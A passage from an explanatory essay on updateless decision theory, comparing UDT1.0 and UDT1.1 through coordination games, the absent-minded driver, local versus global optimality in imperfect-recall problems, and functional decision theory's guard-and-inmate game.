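That guarantee depends on the world program calling S openly. Suppose it calls S on input 1 but a different program, T, on input 2. T always returns what S would return, but its code looks so different that the intuition does not detect that the two are equivalent. It assigns a 70% probability to T returning A on input 2, whatever map S implements. Maps that assign B to input 1 are then worth 14, and those that assign A to it are worth 6. Two maps tie at 14, and an agent that breaks the tie by taking the first in the earlier list chooses the one that assigns B to both inputs. S and T then both return B, and the copies win nothing. As in counterfactual mugging, the agent still has to know which other parts of the world depend on its map.

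Nobody in the exchange could explain in general how to get this knowledge. LessWrong's reference entry treats an agent's probabilities for its own actions as an important input to its calculation. It compares them to a person's knowledge that they probably won't walk into a wall. According to the entry, the problem of logical uncertainty that Dai left open in 2009 still lacks a proper formal treatment.

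Functional decision theory, a related theory developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the same gap. It asks what would follow if the function that the agent computes had a different output. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique, points out that this means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to compute probabilities under such a supposition. The critique suggests supposing instead "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" in the problem at hand, which could be true, since there are possible agents who choose A. This supposition would avoid Nesov's difficulty that a false statement about S implies anything, but the agent would still need probabilities for what the world is like if it is that kind of agent.

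### Strategies with more than one exchange

Earlier in the same discussion, Nesov had raised a different objection to UDT1.1. He argued that a function from inputs to outputs can't represent every strategy, because a strategy may be interactive. The agent receives an input and responds, and the environment then uses that response to prepare the next input. He preferred to describe a strategy as a program.

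A guessing game illustrates the worry that a lookup table would ignore an agent's memory. The agent names a number, hears "higher" or "lower", and names another. A sensible reply to "lower" depends on the previous guess, so a table with a single entry for "lower" wouldn't work. McAllister couldn't see what a large enough lookup table would leave out, since an algorithm's output could depend only on its source code and the input it remembers. Dai then pointed out that the input in both versions of updateless decision theory includes all the agent's memories, as he had defined it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. "Guessed 50, heard lower" and "guessed 25, heard lower" are therefore different inputs, and a map can assign 25 to one and 12 to the other.

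Nesov accepted that this works, but now saw little reason to separate inputs from outputs when the agent could just choose a whole strategy. The reply answers his objection as long as the agent remembers what has happened, but it also makes the set of inputs very large. McAllister noted that an agent that can't assume a limit on its future memory can't assume a limit on the length of its inputs, so it would have infinitely many maps to compare. A finite description of all those maps wouldn't tell the agent how to find the best one, and there might not be a best one. Both versions also require summing utilities over possibly infinitely many sequences of execution histories, and that sum may not be well defined.

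Nesov was untroubled by this. If the task is to name as large a natural number as possible, no answer is best, and an agent does as well as its resources allow. He read Dai's algorithm as a definition of an optimal decision, which leaves open how an agent should compute or approximate one.

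## Matching answers and following different instructions

UDT1.0 can do badly even in games that have a single best map, so its failures are not all due to ties like the one between the two best maps in Dai's problem.

### The coin game

Someone tosses a coin, shows an agent how it landed and asks the agent to choose between $10 and $20. They also simulate the agent to find out what it would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. The agent gets the amount it asked for if the two answers match, and nothing otherwise.

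There are four maps from sides of the coin to answers. Asking for $20 on both sides pays $20, asking for $10 on both sides pays $10, and the two maps that give a different answer for each side pay nothing. UDT1.1 compares these four payoffs and asks for $20 however the coin lands.

A UDT1.0 agent that sees heads considers only its answer to heads. On the fixed-responses reading, it gives some probability p to its asking for $10 on tails, and it keeps p the same whichever answer it is considering now. Then

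EU(ask for $10) = 10p and EU(ask for $20) = 20(1 − p),

so it prefers $10 whenever p is above 2/3. At p = 0.7, for example, the two answers are worth $7 and $6.

Suppose the agent expects its other self to ask for $10, whichever side it sees. It then asks for $10 on both sides, the answers match, and it collects $10. Switching to $20 on only one side would have left it with nothing. Its belief about its other self was correct, and more evidence about its own behaviour would only strengthen that belief.

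McAllister's three conditions don't rule this agent out. In Dai's problem, they left two intuition functions, both of which won. They also leave two in the coin game. In the first, each self is certain that the other self asks for $20, and in the second, each is certain that the other self asks for $10. Both functions are accurate, including about what would follow if one self changed its answer, but one earns the agent half as much as the other.

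In game theory terms, the agent after heads and the agent after tails are two players in a common-payoff game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If neither player randomises, this game has two equilibria, one where both ask for $10 and one where both ask for $20. A UDT1.0 agent with the wrong expectations can end up in the worse one.

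Unlike a refusal to pay in counterfactual mugging, this failure is not caused by updating. The payoff depends on the two answers, not on how the coin landed, so an agent that updated on heads would still compare 10p with 20(1 − p).

On the correlation reading, the agent may do better. Let m₁₀ be the probability that the other self asks for $10 if this one does, and m₂₀ the probability that it asks for $20 if this one does. Asking for $10 is worth 10 · m₁₀, and asking for $20 is worth 20 · m₂₀. If a match is equally likely either way, asking for $20 is worth twice as much, so the symmetry that left the two copies with a tie in Dai's problem leads to the right answer here. But UDT1.0 does not require the agent to believe in this symmetry. An agent with m₁₀ = 0.95 and m₂₀ = 0.4 thinks the two selves' answers are correlated but still asks for $10, because $9.50 is more than $8.

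Beliefs about other deciders that come true if the deciders hold them can also be useful. Armstrong, who developed a decision theory for problems in which an agent may be one of several copies, uses such beliefs and calls them "self-confirming linkings". In the coin game, "my other self will answer as I do" is one such belief, since two selves that both believed it would both ask for $20. Unfortunately, "my other self will ask for $10" is also self-confirming.

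### Two players with the same view

Abram Demski, a co-author of *Understanding Trust*, has described UDT1.1 as a way of selecting the best equilibrium. This description fits the coin game on the fixed-responses reading. Demski was replying to Vladimir Slepnev under Slepnev's forum post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*. Slepnev thought the description was wrong and offered two games to show why.

In the first, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. Each wins $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons.

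These are the payoffs of the coin game multiplied by ten, and again there are two equilibria. But Slepnev said that UDT1.0 can solve this game. He was using the proof-based reading, in which the agent proves what follows if all its instances that receive the same input act alike. Alice and Bob run the same algorithm and receive the same input, so such a proof covers both. The agent can prove that pressing button 1 leads to $100 and pressing button 2 leads to $200, so it presses button 2.

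The fixed-responses reading gives the same result if the agent knows that the other player runs its algorithm on the same input. That reading holds fixed only the agent's responses to *other* inputs. Bob responds to the same input as Alice, so his response changes along with hers.

Demski agreed that UDT1.0 could plausibly solve the game, but he attributed its success to an assumed correlation between Alice and Bob. Nothing in UDT1.0 would make an agent systematically believe in such correlations, and he suspected that a strong guarantee would need UDT1.1.

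Whether UDT1.1 can guarantee matching answers depends on what counts as the input. If Alice and Bob receive exactly the same input, a map consists of a single response, so UDT1.1 does the same calculation as UDT1.0. If either version fails to recognise that Bob runs the same algorithm, so does the other. If each player knows their own name, however, "I am Alice" and "I am Bob" are different inputs, and the game becomes the coin game with higher stakes. An agent that assigns more than a 2/3 probability to pressing button 1 under the other name will press button 1 under this one. In this case, UDT1.1 does guarantee that the answers match.

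The names also matter on the proof-based reading, even though they are useless for playing the game. Alice can no longer prove what would follow if all instances that receive "I am Alice" pressed button 2, because the result also depends on what the algorithm does with "I am Bob".

### Two players with different instructions

In Slepnev's second game, the experimenter tells each player which button to press. The instructions may be the same or different. If both players obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100. If neither does, they win nothing.

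Slepnev does not specify how the experimenter picks the instructions. Suppose the experimenter tosses a separate fair coin for each player, and both players use the same map from instructions to buttons.

| Map | Told 1 | Told 2 | Expected winnings of each player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obey | Press 1 | Press 2 | $500 |
| Always 1 | Press 1 | Press 1 | $175 |
| Always 2 | Press 2 | Press 2 | $175 |
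| Disobey | Press 2 | Press 1 | $0 |

A player who always presses 1 obeys half the time by accident. Two such players both obey with probability 1/4, and exactly one of them obeys with probability 1/2, so each expects ¼ × 500 + ½ × 100 = $175. The coins affect the middle two rows but not which map is best, because obeying pays $500 however they land. If the experimenter always gave both players the same instruction, always pressing 1 would be worth $250, and if the instructions always differed, it would be worth $100.

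UDT1.1 finds the top row and obeys. Slepnev said that UDT1.0 can't solve this game, even though the game has only one equilibrium. A UDT1.0 agent told to press 1 would like to prove that if everyone who hears "press 1" complies, the utility is 500. It can't easily do so, because the other player may have heard "press 2", and the statement doesn't specify how the algorithm responds to that instruction.

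Demski was puzzled. It seemed to him that a player should obey anyway, unless obeying made the other copy less likely to obey.

On the fixed-responses reading, he is clearly right. Let r be the probability that the agent gives to its pressing 2 when told 2. By the table, its two possible responses to "press 1" are worth

EU(press 1) = 500r + 175(1 − r) and EU(press 2) = 175r.

Obeying is better by 175 + 150r, which is positive for every value of r. The same holds for the instruction "press 2", so a UDT1.0 agent obeys both instructions and wins $500. The agent doesn't need to trust its other self, or even have consistent beliefs about it.

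The payoffs make Demski's exception narrower than he suggested. On the correlation reading, r may depend on the response under consideration. The worst case for obeying is a perfect negative correlation, in which the agent obeys one instruction exactly when it disobeys the other. It then chooses between always pressing 1 and always pressing 2, each worth $175. Obeying and disobeying therefore tie in the worst case, and obeying is strictly better under any weaker negative correlation. But an agent that breaks ties by pressing the lower-numbered button would press 1 whatever it heard, and would get $175 when it could have had $500.

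### Reaching an equilibrium or selecting one

Slepnev traced the disagreement to the two readings. Demski was thinking of an agent with a mathematical intuition, which can have beliefs about how its responses are correlated. Slepnev preferred to work with proofs, to separate what is known about the two theories from what people hope they would do in a fuzzier setting. On the proof-based reading, he said, UDT1.1 makes more equilibria reachable but doesn't select among them. UDT1.0 can reach both equilibria of his first game but not the only equilibrium of his second.

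The coin game fits both descriptions. A proof-based UDT1.0 agent that sees heads can prove neither "if I ask for $10, I get $10" nor "if I ask for $20, I get $20", since each depends on its answer to tails. It therefore can't reach either equilibrium, and UDT1.1 makes both reachable by letting it prove things about complete maps. An agent on the fixed-responses reading can reach either equilibrium, depending on p, and UDT1.1 selects the better one. Slepnev is right about the proof-based agent, and Demski is right about the fixed-responses agent. On the proof-based reading, UDT1.1 also has to choose the better equilibrium once it has proved what each map pays, but UDT1.0 makes the same kind of choice in the first button game.

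A small change to the proof-based agent is enough to solve the second button game, so that game is not the best support for Slepnev's view. A commenter on Demski's later post *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* described an agent that looks for provable lower bounds ("if I do this, the utility is at least u") and takes the action with the highest bound. If told to press 1, this agent can prove that obeying earns at least $100 even if the other player disobeys, while the best lower bound it can prove for disobeying is $0. It therefore obeys without considering a whole input-output map. Lower bounds don't help in the coin game, where either answer may earn nothing.

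They don't help with another of Slepnev's examples either. Demski had asked whether assuming a tie-breaking rule was already the essence of UDT1.1. Slepnev answered that every decision theory needs such a rule, and he changed Dai's problem so that both copies prefer one of the two successful arrangements. For example, each copy could get $10 if copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B, $6 if they do the reverse, and nothing if their letters match. There is now a single best map, but copy 1 still can't prove that returning A leads to any particular payoff. The highest lower bound it can prove for either letter is zero.

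The choice is easier for an agent that assigns probabilities to the other copy's answer. If copy 1 gives probability b to copy 2's returning B, then A is worth 10b and B is worth 6(1 − b), so it returns A whenever b is above 3/8. The same threshold applies to copy 2. With even odds, which left the copies tied in Dai's original problem, both now choose the $10 arrangement. But if both expect the reverse arrangement with a probability above 5/8, they will settle on it and get $6 each, and their predictions of each other will be correct.

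Slepnev acknowledged that the difference between the two versions may become less clear once the agent has a mathematical intuition. UDT1.0 might then solve some problems that it can't solve by proof, but he saw no way to find out without first formalising the intuition.

### Using the best policy on one's own

Slepnev's post had begun with a different claim, that in a common-payoff game a player can follow UDT unilaterally, without the seemingly necessary assumption that the other players use it too.

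The argument is short. Take the joint policy with the highest expected utility, and suppose that everyone else plays their part in it. If you depart from yours, the result is some other joint policy, and no joint policy is worth more. You share a utility function with the others, so you can't gain by departing. The best joint policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium. (The reverse doesn't hold, as the $10 equilibrium of the coin game shows.)

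Slepnev turned this into a rule that doesn't refer to the agent's own source code. In a common-payoff game, each player follows the simplest Nash equilibrium that maximises everyone's expected utility, however their beliefs change during play. He had said for years that nobody could use UDT in real life because it required detailed theorems about other people's minds. His new rule requires only that the other players be rational enough to find the same equilibrium. They have no reason to cheat, since everyone wants the same thing.

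The rule doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players assign different utilities to the same outcome. Slepnev called this a "sanity check", because a player who cooperates there needs detailed knowledge of the other player to guard against cheating.

Demski first responded that players who rely on a Nash equilibrium may end up in a poor one. His example was the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. If each expects the other to go after a hare, both do so. Slepnev's rule avoids this when the hunters share a utility function, because it requires the best equilibrium. For hunters with separate utility functions, he proposed an extension to games in which some group of players can jointly secure the highest expected utility for each of its members.

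But another commenter found a gap in the unilateral claim, using a problem devised by a forum user called Psy-Kosh. Ten people who all want to raise money for a charity go into separate rooms, and the organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, one of them, picked at random, becomes a "decider". On tails, nine of them do. Each person learns whether they are a decider, but not how many others there are, and each decider says "yea" or "nay". If they all say "yea", the organiser donates $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they all say "nay", the donation is $700 either way. If they disagree, the charity gets nothing.

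Before the toss, a plan to say "yea" is worth ½ × 1,000 + ½ × 100 = $550, so the group should plan to say "nay" and get $700. But once you learn that you are a decider, the probability of tails rises to 90%, and "yea" seems to be worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910. This second calculation assumes that all the deciders switch to "yea" together, but it counts only the cases in which you are a decider. You are not a decider in the other half of the cases, where the probability of heads is 90% and the same switch gives the charity an expected $190. The average of $910 and $190 is the original $550.

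An updateless agent therefore says "nay", and *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* lists this problem among those its rule solves. The commenter asked what you should do if the other players have all decided to say "yea". The following table gives the expected donation before the toss.

| | You say "yea" | You say "nay" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the others say "yea" | $550 | $130 |
| All the others say "nay" | $355 | $700 |

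If the others say "yea", you should say it too, because a lone "nay" ruins the donation whenever the coin lands tails and you are one of the nine deciders, which happens with probability 9/20. Both rows of the table lead to a Nash equilibrium, and giving the answer from the better one doesn't help you if everyone else gives the other answer.

If you give probability s to the others all saying "yea", and otherwise expect them all to say "nay", then "yea" is better for you when s is above about 0.45, both before and after you learn that you are a decider. So the rule is good advice if you think it at least 55% likely that the others are following it too. In the second button game, you don't need any confidence that the other player will follow the rule, because obeying it gives you a higher payoff whatever they do.

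The commenter suggested that a player is "justified in assuming" that the others use UDT, which is different from not needing the assumption. Slepnev accepted this wording and added that he kept changing his mind about the idea.

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski wrote that UDT1.1 ensures an agent can "hunt stag with itself", but that this doesn't carry over to separate agents. The agent coordinates with itself by choosing behind a veil of ignorance, before it takes account of what it has seen. All its instances share one prior, so they choose behind the same veil. Separate agents may have different priors, and an agent that stays behind its own veil can't find out what the others' veils are like.

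In Psy-Kosh's problem, a small difference in belief is enough for this to go wrong. Saying "yea" is a better joint plan than saying "nay" for anyone who thinks the probability of tails is above 2/3. Suppose nine of the players believe that the coin is fair, and the tenth thinks that tails has a probability of 0.7. All ten care only about the size of the donation and follow Slepnev's rule. The nine plan to say "nay", but the tenth values the "yea" plan at $730 and follows it. If the coin is in fact fair, the expected donation falls from $700 to $355.

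## A forgetful driver, and when local optimality falls short

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the absent-minded driver in 1997. Unlike the agent in the coin game, who answers on two different inputs, the driver may have to answer twice on the same input. He must take the second exit from a motorway to get home, but the exits look identical, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. His payoff is 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for driving past both.

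"Continue, then exit" would be ideal, but he can't follow that plan. A policy gives one response to each observation, and he makes the same observation at both exits. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, independently, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and passes both exits with probability p², so

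EU(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 both give this answer, because with only one observation a complete map is a single response (here, a probability of continuing). But the driver could also decide more narrowly than UDT1.0 does, by considering a change to what he does on this one occasion while holding fixed what he does at the other exit, even though the input there is the same.

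### Reasoning from inside the car

Causal decision theory works in this narrower way. A causal driver considers what continuing now would cause, which depends on which exit he is at, so he needs probabilities for the two exits. The self-indication assumption (SIA) supplies them by weighting each situation according to how often he should expect to be in it. A driver with policy p reaches the first exit once and the second exit p times on average, so the weights are 1 and p.

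| | At the first exit (weight 1) | At the second exit (weight p) | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exit now | 0 | 4 | 4p |
| Continue now | 4 − 3p | 1 | 4 − 2p |

The entry 4 − 3p is his expected payoff on reaching the second exit, where he will leave with probability 1 − p and drive on with probability p. At p = 2/3, both totals are 8/3, so he has no reason to prefer either action and is content to keep randomising as planned. Continuing scores higher at any lower p, and exiting scores higher at any higher p, so 2/3 is the only policy he would endorse while driving.

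*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) separates how one forms beliefs about where one is in such a calculation from the theory of what one's choice affects. The two have to be compatible. Suppose the driver instead splits the probability of each journey equally between the exits he passes on it, which gives the second exit a probability of p/2. A causal driver with these beliefs settles at p ≈ 0.74, slightly too high. An evidential driver, who takes his choice now as a sign of what he does at both exits, gets the right answer from the equal split. With SIA weights, the evidential driver would count the longer journeys twice and choose p ≈ 0.53.

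### Why the best policy passes the local test

In 2016, Jessica Taylor extended the driver's result to any environment in which an agent sees only its current observation. Each state produces an observation, the agent acts on it, and the action (perhaps together with chance) determines the next state, until the run ends in a state with some utility. The agent remembers nothing, so a policy π specifies only the probability of each action given each observation. Runs must have a finite expected length.

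For a given policy, let F(s) be the frequency of state s, meaning the expected number of visits to it in a run. Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of taking action a in state s and following π from then on. After observation o, the SIA weight of a state is F(s) if the state produces o, and zero otherwise. Taylor's local condition is that every action the policy ever takes after o must have the highest possible value of

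Σ_s F(s) · Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over the states that produce o. Taylor proved that every globally optimal policy meets this condition.

The proof starts from a policy that fails it. After some observation, this policy sometimes takes action b although action a has a higher score. Shift a small probability ε from b to a. To first order, each visit to a state s with that observation gains ε · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] on average. Adding up the expected visits, prior expected utility changes by

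ε · Σ_s F(s) · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] + terms of order ε² and smaller.

The sum is positive because a has the higher score. The remaining terms come from runs where the shift changes the agent's action more than once, and these become negligible as ε shrinks. A small enough shift therefore improves the policy, so the policy was not globally optimal.

If the driver continues with probability p = 1/2 and raises p by ε, his expected utility changes by ε − 3ε². The second term is the loss from journeys on which the shift makes him continue at both exits, so that he gets 1 instead of 4. The change is an improvement as long as ε is below 1/3. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) warns that the local score is a first-order approximation and can mislead about large changes. For example, a driver who always exits would calculate that continuing just once is worth 4, but always continuing gets him only 1.

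Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, trace the single-observation case back to Piccione and Rubinstein. They also restate a later result that a policy passes the local test exactly when no small shift towards any action raises its prior expected utility to first order.

By the theorem, even a causal reasoner has reason to pay in counterfactual mugging if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent. When Omega asks for $100, the agent assigns weight 1/2 to being the real agent and 1/2 to being the copy. With Dai's numbers, its weighted totals are 5,050 for paying and 100 for refusing, the same figures that an updateless agent compares.

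A predictor might not run copies of the agent, however. Cooper and colleagues let another party's behaviour depend on the agent's policy through an arbitrary function, and ask when the agent can treat that party as if it had sampled the agent's action several times. This works exactly when the function is a polynomial that can be written with non-negative coefficients. For other differentiable functions, they construct a more general weighting under which the best policy still passes the local test. But if the other party's behaviour can jump abruptly as the policy changes, in some cases no reasonable weighting always works.

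### Policies that pass and still do badly

The converse of the theorem is false, since a policy can pass the local test without being optimal. Dai showed this by changing the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both. The driver should always continue, but "always exit" also passes the local test. A driver with that policy is certain that he is at the first exit. If he continued just this once, he would leave at the second exit and get 0, so he prefers to exit and get 1.

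The prior expected utility is now 1 − p + 2p², and a third policy, p = 1/4, also passes the test. Exiting and continuing both score 1 under this policy, so the driver has no reason to change it, although its expected utility of 7/8 is the lowest of any policy. Cooper and colleagues found the same problem in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. The best policy there, cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, passes the test, but so does the worst, cooperating with a probability of about 0.36.

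UDT1.0 avoids this mistake because it evaluates the consequences of continuing on this input, which it receives at both exits. So "always exit" passes Taylor's test without being locally optimal. A policy is locally optimal if the agent can't improve it by changing the response to a single observation everywhere that observation occurs. The two standards can differ only when an observation can recur within a run. If none can, prior expected utility is linear in the response to each observation, so any change to that response that helps at all helps to first order. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) accordingly notes that the equilibria of causal and evidential decision theory coincide in games without absent-mindedness.

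With several observations, even a locally optimal policy can be a poor one, as asking for $10 on both sides of the coin is in the coin game. The driver's original problem gives another example if we add coloured signs. Suppose one exit has a red sign and the other a blue one, and a fair coin decides which comes first. The driver sees the colour in front of him but still can't remember whether he has passed the other sign. If he continues with probability r at red and q at blue, then

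EU(r, q) = 2r + 2q − 3rq.

Continuing with probability 2/3 at both colours is worth 4/3, as it was without the signs. If he keeps q at 2/3, changing r has no effect because the two terms containing r cancel. The same holds for changing q alone, so the policy is locally optimal. But always continuing at red and always exiting at blue is worth 2, since he gets home whenever red comes first and otherwise leaves at the first exit and gets 0.

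UDT1.1 compares complete maps and finds this one, along with its equally good mirror image. To find it, a UDT1.0 agent on the fixed-responses reading needs suitable expectations about what it does at the other colour. If it expects to continue half the time there, it will always continue at the sign it sees. The same reasoning applies at both colours, so it drives past both exits and gets a payoff of 1.

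*Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) points out that, even without absent-mindedness, taking the best action at every observation need not produce the best policy. In some problems it does. With the driver's original payoffs, for example, only one policy passes the local test. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) proves a similar equivalence for negotiations in which the person who receives the offers has lost track of time. The same equilibrium behavior is possible whether she decides offer by offer or commits beforehand to a probability of accepting. An analyst can therefore find the equilibria without specifying the recipient's beliefs about the date.

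### Teams that share a strategy

A forgetful agent resembles a team whose members must all follow the same strategy. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) study such teams in common-payoff games. In a symmetric strategy profile, interchangeable players use the same strategy, which may be random. The profile is a local optimum if no small change that keeps those players' strategies identical would raise the payoff. Emmons and colleagues prove that every such optimum is a Nash equilibrium, so no player can raise the payoff by deviating alone, whether the deviation is small or large.

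They note that their proof resembles Taylor's. Suppose one player could gain by switching to action a. If there are n players interchangeable with that player, counting the player itself, and each switches to a with a small probability ε, the chance that exactly one switches is about nε, while the chance that two or more do is of order ε². For small enough ε, the gain from a single switch outweighs any loss from several players switching, so the payoff rises and the original profile was not a local optimum.

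One of their examples has two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. This is close to Dai's problem of the two copies, except that the taxis have no numbers to tell them apart. The best symmetric strategy is therefore for each to toss a fair coin, for an expected payoff of 1.5, and neither taxi can improve on this by changing its strategy alone.

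Two taxis can improve on it by changing together. The payoff rises if one becomes slightly more likely to drive home and the other slightly more likely to drive to work. Emmons and colleagues show that, outside degenerate games, a symmetric local optimum remains optimal under small joint changes if and only if nobody randomises. Degenerate games include those in which the players' randomising makes no difference to the payoff. The driver with coloured signs fits this pattern, because if he raises r from 2/3 by a small amount δ and lowers q by the same amount, his expected payoff rises from 4/3 to 4/3 + 3δ².

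This instability can help an agent searching for a better policy, because small joint changes increase its expected payoff. A deterministic local optimum is harder to leave. In the coin game, suppose the agent asks for $10 on both sides and then shifts a probability δ to $20 on each side. Its expected payoff becomes 10 − 20δ + 30δ², which is below $10 until δ exceeds 2/3.

Emmons and colleagues tested how common unstable optima are by generating games with two to five players and two to five actions, 100 for each combination, and making 20 attempts to solve each game. When the payoffs were random, the best symmetric solution they found involved randomising in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on size. When the highest payoffs always went to players who chose the same action, the best solution they found never involved randomising. Single attempts often stopped at an inferior solution, and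 in some settings only 24% reached the best known solution. The best of ten attempts reached it at least 87% of the time.

### The cost of looking for the global optimum

Researchers accept local conditions partly because the global optimum can be hard to find. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as maximising a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities, such as 4p − 3p² for the driver. This is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Even deciding whether some policy reaches a given value, to within a fixed margin, is NP-complete. The policies that pass the causal test are the points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum, and ordinary numerical methods can approach these points. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that at least one such policy always exists.

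Tewolde and colleagues compared several methods on 61 problems. In some, an evaluator tests an agent in simulations that the agent can't distinguish from real deployment, so the agent is in much the same position as the driver. In others, an agent searches for suitable candidates but must forget the unsuitable ones to protect their privacy. The rest were random decision trees. A commercial solver that aims for a guaranteed global optimum finished on only 28% of the problems.

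The most successful local methods belonged to a family called regret matching. For each action at each observation, the algorithm keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current mixture. It then chooses each action that has a positive total with probability proportional to that total. In 70% to 74% of the problems, regret-matching methods reached the best value that any method found. Projected gradient descent, which takes small steps in the direction that raises utility fastest, did so in 44%, and usually took longer.

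On the problems for which Tewolde and colleagues give detailed results, the local methods found the optimum whenever the solver had established what it was. But on one random tree with about 42,000 nodes, the solver found a policy worth 0.69 before it ran out of time, while the best local method reached only 0.65. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which the gradient and regret-matching methods all stop at a policy whose value can be arbitrarily far below that of the best one.

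### Leaving a poor optimum by sampling

Taylor also proposed a way to reach the global optimum through local decisions. He mentioned it alongside the theorem when UDT1.0's lack of joint planning came up in a later forum discussion. The proposal uses Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, which runs a random process whose long-run frequencies match a chosen distribution. The players in a common-payoff game play many practice rounds before the real one.

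1. In the first round, every player acts at random.
2. In each later round, a shared random number picks one player. The others repeat their last actions.
3. The chosen player looks at the last round's payoff u. With probability e^(−α(u − u_min)) it draws a new action at random, and otherwise it repeats its last one.

Here u_min is the lowest possible payoff and α sets how reluctant the players are to give up a good result. No player plans for the team or works out what a different action would have earned. In the long run, though, the share of rounds the players spend at each joint action is proportional to e^(αU), where U is that joint action's payoff. This is because a joint action with a higher payoff comes up more often but is harder to leave, and the two effects cancel exactly, so moves between any two joint actions that differ in one player's choice are equally frequent in each direction.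 With a large enough α, the players spend nearly all their time at the best joint actions.

In the coin game, suppose one player chooses the agent's answer to heads and another chooses its answer to tails. With α at 0.5 per dollar, both players eventually ask for $20 in 99.3% of rounds. If both start by asking for $10, they take about 300 rounds on average to leave that arrangement. Raising α to 1 makes the final result almost perfect but increases the wait to about 44,000 rounds. One commenter objected that so little exploration would make the method hard to use. Taylor replied that the aim was to solve the theoretical problem, and that standard sampling methods are much faster but require the players to compute what other actions would have led to.

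Log-linear learning, a rule from game theory, is closely related to the procedure. According to *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning* (2023), it can also reach the most efficient equilibrium when players with identical interests play the same game repeatedly. Many other learning rules guarantee only that the players reach some equilibrium, which may be a poor one.

The practice rounds could be simulated. Taylor suggested using a series of similar one-off games, whose players have more and more computing power and can simulate the earlier games. The players would still need the shared random number and the same goal. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma follows the procedure with its own payoff, both end up defecting. Whenever one happens to defect while the other cooperates, the defector gets the highest payoff and rarely reconsiders, while the cooperator gets the lowest and soon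 tries something else.

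## Functional decision theory and the choice between acts and policies

The choice between optimising one response and optimising a whole map also arises in functional decision theory (FDT). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presented FDT as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. It therefore cooperates with an identical twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both compute the same function.

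To make such comparisons, the agent uses a graph of what depends on what, with a separate node for the function's output on each observation. After observing x, it sets the node for x to each available act in turn, follows the arrows to see what else changes, and takes the act with the highest expected utility. Like a UDT1.0 agent, it does a new calculation for each observation, setting a different node each time.

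Setting a node also cuts any arrows leading into it. So unless an arrow runs from one of the agent's outputs to another, the agent leaves its responses to other observations at their prior probabilities. Dai's description of UDT1.0 allowed the correlation reading, but this procedure builds in the fixed-responses reading. Yudkowsky and Soares mentioned an evidential variant that could preserve the correlations but had no way to define the probabilities it needs.

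### The guard and the inmate

The forum post *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a game in which this causes a problem. Someone clones a deterministic agent and randomly makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate. Each copy learns its role, and the two play a Prisoner's Dilemma without communicating. The guard gets one point more than an inmate would in the same position. Each cell of the payoff table gives the inmate's payoff first.

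| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

The guard sets the node for "I am the guard", while the inmate's act depends on the node for "I am the inmate". Neither node depends on the other, so the guard treats the inmate's act as fixed. If the guard assigns probability c to the inmate cooperating, its expected payoff is 8c − 4 from cooperating and 6c from defecting. Defecting is better by 4 − 2c, which is always positive. The inmate's calculation gives the same margin, so both defect. The guard gets 0 and the inmate gets −1, whereas they would have got 4 and 3 if both had cooperated. An agent that anticipated the game would rather commit to cooperating in both roles than remain an FDT agent.

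According to the post, appealing to a shared computation behind both outputs doesn't help, because setting the guard's node cuts its link to whatever lies behind it.

The post compares the failure to Dai's problem of the two copies and attributes it to evaluating single acts. But the calculation above also assumes that the guard considers only the outcomes in which it is the guard. Under the prior, the agent is equally likely to be the guard or the inmate, and its output for "guard" also determines what its twin does when the agent is the inmate. Averaged over the two roles, its payoff is 3.5 if it cooperates in both, 0.5 if it cooperates in only one, and −0.5 if it defects in both. Switching from defection to cooperation in one role raises this average, whatever the agent does in the other role. An agent that judges by its prior therefore cooperates, even if it chooses one response at a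 time.

A heavier penalty for cooperating alone shows the weakness of choosing single responses. Suppose a lone cooperator gets −9 as the inmate or −8 as the guard. The averages become 3.5 for cooperating in both roles, −1.5 for cooperating in one and −0.5 for defecting in both. On the fixed-responses reading, the agent now cooperates in one role only if it assigns a probability above 1/6 to cooperating in the other. An agent that assigns a lower probability defects in both roles, so its expectation that it would defect proves correct.

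| How the agent chooses | Original payoffs | Heavier penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single responses, after updating on its role | Defects | Defects |
| Complete maps, after updating on its role | Defects | Defects |
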